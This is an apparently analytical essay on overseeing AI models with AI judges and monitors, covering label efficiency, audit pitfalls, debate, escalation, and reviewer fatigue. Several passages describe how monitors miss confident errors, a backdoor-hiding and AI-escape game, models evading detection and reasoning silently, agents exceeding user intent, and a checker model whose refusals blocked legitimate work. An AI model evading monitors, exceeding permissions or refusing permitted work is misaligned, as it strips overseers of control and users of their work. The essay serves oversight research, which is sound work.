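| Most that one label can be worth | 1.55 labels | 1.03 labels |
| Most that 200 labels can be worth | 309 labels | 207 labels |

The judge's agreement rate stays the same, but its verdicts go from moderately useful to almost worthless for estimating the model's score. An overseer who has labelled a random sample of the new model's outputs can calculate ρ² from it, and a drop in ρ² would show this decline.

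Shared errors can tighten the limit further. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing the model's answers with its own, and the model solves every question the judge solves, plus some others. Whenever the model is wrong, the judge has made the same mistake and accepts the answer. Dorner and colleagues show that a label can then be worth at most 1.125 labels. If the judge assesses several such models, it also ranks them in reverse order of accuracy, because it marks each extra correct answer as a mistake.

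### Does confidence raise the limit?

A confidence score carries more information than a bare verdict, so it might save more labels. Dorner and colleagues' Theorem 10 covers this case. Let r be the probability that an output is correct given the judge's score, so that any miscalibration has already been removed. They define soft agreement as the average probability that r assigns to the true label. For calibrated scores,

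soft agreement = 1 − 2m, where m is the average of r(1 − r),

and ρ² is at most 1 − m / [b(1 − b)]. If soft agreement is no higher than b, then m is at least (1 − b)/2. Substituting this gives ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b), so a label can be worth at most 2b labels. This is never more than two, and it is 1.6 for a model that is right 80% of the time.

Confidence can therefore overcome the limit only if it is informative enough to raise soft agreement above the model's own accuracy. The theorem is narrower than the result for plain verdicts because it covers only the standard correction method, not every unbiased one.

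Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU, using the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each model's answers. The probabilities saved more labels than plain verdicts did, but each label was still worth less than two when the judge evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model. Each label was worth slightly more than two for Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge.

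A judge much more accurate than the model can save more labels. If the judge makes at least ε times as many errors as the model, each label used with the judge can replace at most 2/ε labels used alone. Saving 90% of the labels would require a judge that makes no more than a fifth as many errors as the model. This is possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, but not when the judge has fallen behind the model.

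The limit does not apply to methods that accept some bias. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the model's failure rate together with the judge's error detection rate and false-alarm rate. They use the labelled sample to set a plausible range for each of the judge's rates, then find the most likely combination within those ranges. The ranges narrow as more labels are added. Restricting the rates in this way keeps a few unusual labels from producing an implausible estimate, but introduces bias if the true rates fall outside the ranges.

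The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all cases alike. Grouping cases by the judge's confidence and estimating the rates separately in each group reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as many labels. So confidence can help an overseer use labels efficiently even if it is a poor sign that a model has outgrown its judge. The labelled outputs still have to come from the model being assessed.

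### An audit that falls because the model improved

Checks on fresh outputs can also raise false alarms. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied systems in which a separate checker scores each requirement. A developer might audit a checker by measuring how well its scores separate fully successful outputs from failures. That measure may fall because the model now makes different mistakes, even if the checker works as well as before.

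In one test, a model solved school maths problems, and an output counted as successful only if the final answer was correct and in a box. One checker scored just the format. The table shows the results after further training improved the model.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs in the required format | 42% | 98% |
| Outputs that met both requirements | 30% | 65% |
| Failures that were in the right format (q) | 16% | 96% |
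| AUROC, successes against format failures | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| AUROC, successes against other failures | 0.507 | 0.489 |
| AUROC, successes against all failures | 0.919 | 0.506 |

The format checker still separated successes from format failures almost perfectly. But most of the remaining failures had the right format and the wrong answer, and a format checker can't tell those from successes. The audit combines the two comparisons:

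S = (1 − q)S_F + qS_M,

where S is the audit result, S_F is the AUROC against format failures and S_M is the AUROC against failures that met the format. As the model masters the format, q approaches 1 and the audit depends less and less on the ability it was meant to measure. Even a perfect format checker would have dropped from 0.922 to 0.519.

A developer who knows only S and q can calculate the range of possible values for S_F. It runs from (S − q)/(1 − q), or 0 if that is negative, to S/(1 − q), or 1 if that is greater than 1. Before training, the range was 0.90 to 1. Afterwards it was 0 to 1, so the audit no longer provided any information about how well the checker recognised format failures.

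The same audit can favour the worse of two checkers. In a test with simplified engine designs, a perfect feasibility checker scored 0.515, while an imperfect one scored 0.532 because its scores also contained a little information about the other requirement, the engine's mass.

### Retraining on the false alarm

A developer who accepted the falling result might retrain the checker on the model's new outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with language models that designed programs for analysing heart signals on small devices. The checker had to identify designs that would exceed the device's limits on time, processor cycles and memory. The table shows the checker's AUROC on designs the language models produced before their further training, for two model families and two kinds of checker.

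| Checker | Llama, neural network | Llama, decision trees | Phi, neural network | Phi, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Retrained on new designs, labelled for overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| Retrained on new designs, labelled for device limits | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Same, with an equal number of old designs added | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

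Retraining with labels for overall success damaged a perfect checker in all four cases. When the retrained checkers filtered designs, the share of selected designs that broke the limits rose by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points. A rule to retrain the checker whenever the audit result fell by 0.05 would have triggered retraining in all four cases, although none of the checkers was faulty. Retraining didn't reliably improve the audit result either.

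Correct labels helped, but one checker still got much worse. The improved language models rarely broke the device limits, so the new designs contained too few examples of the violations the checker had to recognise. Adding old designs, which included such violations, prevented the decline in every case.

In a separate test by Cieślak and Łubiński, a small text classifier improved more from added examples of the failure it was meant to detect than from random examples. Trained with only eight examples of the failure, it had an AUROC of 0.545. Adding 80 random examples raised this to 0.550, while adding 80 examples of the failure raised it to 0.606.

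A developer can also use a stock of old failures to correct the audit. The simplest way is to test the checker directly against its own kind of failure. Alternatively, the developer can build two test sets with known values of q and solve the equation above for S_F. If q is 0.2 in one set and 0.8 in the other, and each audit result is accurate to within 0.01, the estimate of S_F is accurate to within about 0.017.

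These checkers were small classifiers, not AI judges, and the retraining experiment used a single benchmark. But the effect on the audit follows from arithmetic, so it also applies to a judge that scores one criterion in a longer list. Testing a judge on old failures shows only whether it can still detect mistakes that models used to make, so an overseer also needs to test it on fresh errors from the new model.

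### Disagreement between judges

A second judge can reveal errors without labels. If two judges must each accept or reject an output and they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their disagreement rate. If they disagree on 20% of outputs, their error rates average at least 10%.

The rate at which two judges disagree gives a minimum for their average error rate but no maximum, because it leaves out the cases where both are wrong. The leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study had an average error rate of 11%, and errors by models from different developers had a correlation of 0.42. Two such judges would disagree on about 11% of cases, which proves only that their average error rate is at least 5.7%, about half the real figure.

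Disagreement can even fall while judging gets worse. If each judge's error rate rose to 15% and the correlation between their errors rose to 0.7, the judges would disagree on only about 8% of cases. An increase in disagreement is a good reason to label more outputs, but low or falling disagreement doesn't show that the judges are accurate.

Panels of AI judges from different developers may use disagreement better than panels of judges from one developer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), panels of AI judges read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one, and then discussed it among themselves. The researchers had instructed some judges to start with a correct belief about the topic and others with a false one.

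Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges were a mix of GPT, Claude and Gemini models. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. The difference between these two changes was statistically significant, but the mixed judges also had different personas, so using different models may not explain all of the benefit. With panels of three, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

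Discussion can also remove the disagreement that would have served as a warning. In panels of three Claude judges, those in the minority often switched to the majority view, and judges who started with the correct belief switched more often than those who started with the false one. Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. An overseer who wants to track disagreement should record each judge's verdict before any discussion.

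### What debate does for human judges' confidence

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers before the judge decides. Each has a reason to point out flaws in the other's case, which could correct the judge's mistake or at least make the judge less sure of it. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

Early evidence came from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), in which people judged questions about stories they hadn't read. The debaters had read the stories and could quote short passages. When the debaters were people, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, with calibration errors of 0.11 and 0.17. But in both formats, judges were overconfident in their most confident judgements. After human debates, 88% of judgements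 made with at least 95% confidence were right. With GPT-4 as the debater, debate and consultancy gave similar accuracy and calibration.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters selected for persuasiveness and found a clearer benefit. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates. When the researchers dropped judgements with confidence below 75%, coverage fell to 65% and accuracy rose to 94%. Debate also gave higher accuracy than consultancy at every confidence threshold.

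Later studies used claims about the real world, on which people may already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate improved human judges' Brier score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the judges' confidence was less accurate than that at first and only slightly more accurate after a debate.

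Carro and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and false beliefs about unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. In a larger set of judgements that included people who later joined group discussions, 61.3% were right after the debate. People's confidence helped to identify their better judgements, as 75.0% of those made with at least 85% confidence were right, but these were only 27.6% of the set.

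### Weaker models as judges of debates

Khan and colleagues also measured GPT-4-Turbo's confidence on the debates that people had judged. The model was consistently overconfident. It sometimes remained more than 98% confident even when swapping the order of the answers reversed its decision. As with people, its judgements above any confidence threshold were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Abstaining below a threshold therefore gave better results after debates, but the model's confidence was still not trustworthy.

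In those experiments, the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't, so debate helped partly by passing on information. An outgrown judge may see everything relevant and still fail to understand it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this situation with questions on maths, logic, science and other subjects, where the judge and debaters saw the same material. Debate again beat consultancy, but weak judges did little or no better with debate than when they answered the questions alone.

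Debate had a clearer advantage at exposing errors. When the stronger model chose which answer to defend, judges noticed its wrong choices much more often if an opponent argued against it than if it argued alone. But with an opponent, they also accepted somewhat fewer of its correct choices.

Debate also has mixed effects on newer judges. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models showed no significant change.

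*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, a stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second copy of that model acted as a critic who could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged the solution. In three of five pairings, the judge's verdicts were significantly better with the critic than with the proposer alone. There, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 points, while its rejections of correct solutions changed little.

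The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In one of the two pairings that didn't improve, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise what the critic had written instead of testing it. This explanation is tentative because it rests on five pairings.

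A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange, so this kind of help can need fairly little compute. The experiments measured verdicts but not confidence, so they don't show whether a critic makes abstention more informative. To learn whether a critic would help with a new model, a developer would first need to compare the critic's and the judge's verdicts on labelled outputs from that model, then read a sample of the judge's responses to see whether it checks the objections.

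## How should oversight that escalates uncertain cases allow for confident errors?

Escalation only protects against errors in cases the judge marks as uncertain. As a model improves, the judge may miss more of its mistakes while still reporting high confidence, so they never reach a reviewer. The judge may also escalate so many cases that reviewers can't examine each one properly. Raising the confidence required to skip review helps catch the missed mistakes but gives reviewers even more cases.

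### Ten thousand outputs from two models

Suppose a judge assesses 10,000 outputs from a weaker model and then 10,000 from a stronger one, with rates taken from earlier examples. The weaker model is right half the time. The judge abstains on 10% of its correct outputs and 30% of its wrong ones, then accepts 90% of the remaining correct outputs and rejects 68% of the remaining wrong ones. The stronger model is right 80% of the time. The judge abstains on 10% of its correct outputs and 10% of its wrong ones, then accepts 95% of the remaining correct outputs and rejects 17% of the remaining wrong ones.

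| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs: accepted / rejected / escalated | 4,050 / 450 / 500 | 6,840 / 360 / 800 |
| Wrong outputs: accepted / rejected / escalated | 1,120 / 2,380 / 1,500 | 1,494 / 306 / 200 |
| Abstention rate | 20% | 10% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 21.7% | 17.9% |
| Share of errors rejected or escalated | 78% | 25% |

Only the 68% and 17% figures are measured. They come from Zhou and colleagues' experiment, in which the judges never abstained. A judge with useful confidence scores might therefore do somewhat better on the cases it doesn't escalate.

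With the stronger model, the figures an overseer usually tracks all improve. Reviewers have half as many cases, and accepted outputs are more often right. But the judge now stops only 506 of the model's 2,000 errors. The number of accepted errors rises by a third, even though the stronger model makes fewer than half as many errors as the weaker one.

The stronger model's escalated outputs are also no more likely to be wrong than its other outputs. The error rate among escalated outputs was 75% for the weaker model but is 20% for the stronger one. That matches the stronger model's overall error rate, so reviewers would find errors just as often if they picked its outputs at random.

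### Which figure to watch

A person who relies on one accepted output cares about the chance that it is wrong, which fell from 21.7% to 17.9%. An overseer responsible for total damage should track the number of accepted errors, weighted by harm. If all errors are equally harmful, total damage rises by a third. Total damage falls only if the stronger model's accepted errors are, on average, less than three quarters as harmful as the weaker model's.

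The share of errors caught is the best measure of the judge's own contribution, but it can also mislead if a few errors cause most of the harm. Suppose 20 of the stronger model's 2,000 errors are each as harmful as 1,000 ordinary ones. A judge that caught 506 ordinary errors and none of the 20 severe ones would catch 25% of the errors but prevent only about 2% of the harm.

Whether the judge is worth using depends on how harmful errors are compared with the cost of reviewing. Let one review cost 1 unit, let a wrongly rejected output also cost 1, and let an accepted error cost h. If reviewers find every error they see, the total costs for 10,000 outputs are:

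| Policy | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 5,000h | 2,000h |
| Use the judge and review what it escalates | 1,120h + 2,450 | 1,494h + 1,360 |
| Have people review everything | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The judge is the best choice when h is between about 0.6 and 6.7 for the weaker model, and between 2.7 and 5.8 for the stronger one. Below these ranges, errors do too little harm to justify the judge's interruptions, and above them, people should review everything.

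### When reviewers have too many cases

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every error they receive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this assumption. Claude Code, a coding agent, can ask its user to approve each risky command. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it in only 13.6% of sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which judges whether to allow each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

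Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, the results suggest that reviewers become much less attentive when they make many similar decisions.

Suppose the judge in the example was uncertain about the stronger model's work and escalated 6,000 outputs, including 1,600 of the 2,000 errors. Reviewers who recognised 90% of errors would catch 1,440 of them. If they did no better than the testers late in a session, they would catch only 80, and escalation would have done little to protect people even though the abstention rate had correctly indicated a problem.

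In Anthropic's test, people were also worse at catching the commands that the classifier missed than those it caught. They blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked (137 of 937), but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). A quick human check may therefore be least useful for a judge's confident errors.

People may be more attentive when they make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those users probably wanted a different plan, but an overseer could test whether grouping related cases into one decision helps reviewers find more errors.

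Blocking every case that lacks a verdict avoids the queue but can stop a lot of legitimate work. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested three coding products with a different model checking whether actions were authorised. In two of them, the number of unauthorised actions missed didn't fall. In Claude Code, it fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the new checker, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer in the second stage of checking, and the product blocks any action that gets no verdict. Wrongly blocked authorised actions rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. Counting only misses would have made the new checker look much better at its job.

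### Escalating to a somewhat stronger judge

A stronger judge might review uncertain cases when people can't review them all, but it wouldn't receive the confident errors, because a cascade like the one Jung and colleagues designed passes on only uncertain cases. In the example, even a perfect second judge would receive only 200 of the stronger model's 2,000 errors, and the 1,494 accepted errors would remain.

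Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how much a stronger overseer helps. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and the model it oversees, and rated both with Elo scores, a system from chess that turns differences in rating into chances of winning. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and the other model's is H, then

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

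Each model has one rating as an overseer and another as the model being overseen. Engels and colleagues related both to the model's Chatbot Arena rating, a measure of general ability. In their framework, skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play it, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once further ability no longer helps.

The four games tested were debate, Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden opponent. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious fault in a working program and the overseer has to flag it. In Wargames, a model playing an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. The table shows how the ratings changed as models became more capable, and the estimated chance of successful oversight when the overseen model is 400 points ahead of its overseer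 in general ability.

| Game | Overseer's rating | Overseen model's rating | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Roughly constant | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly constant | 9.4% |

On Chatbot Arena, a 400-point gap means users would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. Debate seems to do much better than the other games, but a judge choosing at random would succeed 50% of the time.

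The estimates allow for oversight in several steps, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances at each step are multiplied together. Suppose ratings in a game rise one for one with general ability, and the overseer would have a 600-point advantage over an equally capable model. One step across a 400-point gap then succeeds 76% of the time, while two steps of 200 points succeed 91% of the time each, or 83% together. If the overseer instead has a 100-point disadvantage, one step succeeds about 5% of the time and two steps only about 2%. Adding intermediate models therefore reduces the chance of success unless the task favours the overseer.

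These steps differ from a cascade of judges, in which every judge assesses the same model's outputs, but the rating formula can also show what a cascade gains from a stronger judge. Replacing a judge that succeeds 10% of the time with one 100 points higher in general ability raises the success rate to about 17% if skill at the task rises one for one with general ability, but only to about 11% if skill rises a quarter as fast. In Backdoor Code, the overseer's rating hardly rose with general ability, so an overseer should test a stronger judge on the task before paying for it.

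Engels and colleagues also found that more capable models hid backdoors that worked more often but were no harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that stronger models' ordinary mistakes were harder to find. The faults in Backdoor Code were deliberate and fairly simple, and Engels and colleagues note that many would be obvious to people. They measured wins rather than confidence, and their success rates for several steps come from fitted lines, so the figures are only a rough guide.

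### Monitors in use in 2026

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, write that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own internal models. A monitor may be weaker than the agent it watches. Anthropic's classifier originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it could also supervise the stronger Opus 4.6.

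Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier in which a fast first stage gives a yes-or-no verdict, then a second stage reasons about only the flagged actions before deciding whether to block them. On 10,000 real actions, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

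The second stage can clear a flagged action but can't catch one the first stage allowed, so it can't reduce the number of misses and may increase it. Anthropic accepted this because a false alarm interrupts useful work. To catch confident errors, a second judge also has to review some of the actions the first judge allowed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as destructive but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

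The system stops the agent and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. This rule is easy to run and understand, but it counts only blocked actions, so a dangerous action that the classifier allows does nothing to trigger human review.

Anthropic considers the classifier, with its 17% miss rate, an improvement for users who would otherwise let the agent act unchecked, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully. It advises against replacing careful human review with the classifier on high-stakes infrastructure. This fits the comparison above, provided the human review is careful.

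The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tracked whether such monitoring is becoming less reliable. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (May 2026), drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. In a summary of that work, Taylor warned that much current oversight was likely to erode without effective intervention. By October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated that capabilities had advanced faster than several of the practices used to oversee leading systems.

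In December, AISI published results from its tests of new models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties monitoring relies on were weakening, some faster than expected. One of these properties is that models write out their reasoning, which monitors typically read along with the agent's actions (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The hardest problems earlier models solved this way would take the student about six minutes. AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at avoiding detection in some tests.

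According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. A monitor with less evidence might become less confident and escalate more cases. But it might also find nothing suspicious and stay confident, in which case overseers could not detect the problem from the number of escalations.

### Review some confident verdicts at random

The most important safeguard is to have people review a random sample of the judge's confident verdicts. This takes reviewers' time away from cases the judge doubts, but the resulting drop in errors found is smallest when escalation has stopped working. In the example, moving 300 reviews from escalated outputs to accepted ones would find about 160 fewer errors with the weaker model, but only about 6 fewer with the stronger one.

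The judge can't do much of this checking itself, because once it is no more accurate than the model, its verdicts can at most halve the number of labels needed. Reviewers also need enough time for each case, since Anthropic's testers noticed few of the classifier's misses. Mixing random checks with escalated cases, without telling reviewers which is which, would keep them from assuming that confident verdicts are right.

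Random checks measure how many errors get through, but they stop few of them. A sample of 300 accepted outputs from the stronger model would contain about 54 of its 1,494 accepted errors. Random checks also tend to miss rare disasters. If one accepted output in 10,000 contained a disastrous error, a sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including one.

An overseer can get more from the same budget by checking high-stakes outputs more often. To estimate the total number of errors, the overseer counts each error found as 1/π errors, where π is the chance that the output was selected. For example, if reviewers check every output that affects a production system and a random 2% of the rest, each error they find among the rest counts as 50.

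Planting known errors is another way to test for rare failures. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to test Anthropic's classifier. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve it, and Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Planted errors are easy to score because testers already know the right verdict, but Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate on real work.

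### Recalibrate for each new model

A threshold chosen on an older model's outputs may not suit a new model's, so an overseer should recalibrate the judge whenever the judged model changes. Recalibrating requires newly labelled cases. Jung and colleagues used 500, which at five minutes each would take about 42 hours to label for every new version and every type of task.

Recalibration also gets harder as the model improves, because errors become scarce. If the model is right 98% of the time, a sample of 500 outputs contains only about 10 errors. Even if the judge caught all 10, we could conclude only that it confidently accepts at most about 21% of errors, at the 90% confidence level that Jung and colleagues used.

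An overseer could therefore run a small test after a minor update and save full recalibration for major versions and high-stakes tasks. A stricter threshold is a reasonable precaution until the results are in, since it reduced failures in Saeed and colleagues' experiments, but it should be temporary because it sends more cases to reviewers. A new judge needs the same treatment as a new model, as the checker that refused to answer shows.

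### Decide in advance when to replace the judge

In the example, an overseer could defend the judge by citing the lower abstention rate and the lower error rate among accepted outputs. Choosing the measure and the limit beforehand prevents this selective reading.

For example, an overseer might collect 60 of the new model's known errors and replace the judge if the judge rejects or escalates fewer than 30 of them. A judge that really catches 78% of errors would almost always pass this test, one that catches 40% would pass about 7% of the time, and one that catches 25% would almost never pass. If the model fails on 20% of tasks, collecting 60 errors takes about 300 labelled outputs.

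Replacing a judge is expensive, and a better one may not exist, so the rule should also specify what happens if the judge isn't replaced. For example, people could review everything, or the model could be limited to work where mistakes would do little harm. Taylor notes that *Loss of Oversight* recommends investing in newer oversight methods as a fallback.

A developer under pressure to release a model may be tempted to relax its own limit. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, such as whether a monitor would detect agents acting without permission. An evaluator could also hold the developer to a limit they had agreed on beforehand.

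### Check the judge when abstentions fall

When the abstention rate falls, an overseer should find out why. A lower rate saves reviewers' time, but the judge may just be noticing fewer errors.

Checking after every statistically significant change in the abstention rate could mean checking constantly. With 10,000 outputs in each period, chance rarely moves a 20% abstention rate by more than about 1.1 points between periods, so almost any real change will be statistically significant. An overseer should set a larger minimum change, such as three points, and start with a check that takes little effort.

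One option is to label 50 of the outputs the judge rejected. In the example, if the judge still rejected 68% of the stronger model's errors when it gave a verdict, about 39 of the 50 would be wrong. If it rejected only 17%, about 23 would be. The number of wrong outputs in the sample could also fall because the judge had started rejecting more correct ones, and a sample this small can't distinguish the two causes. But either problem justifies a larger test that includes accepted outputs.

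A steady abstention rate isn't proof that the judge is still reliable either, so random checks should continue even when the rate doesn't move.
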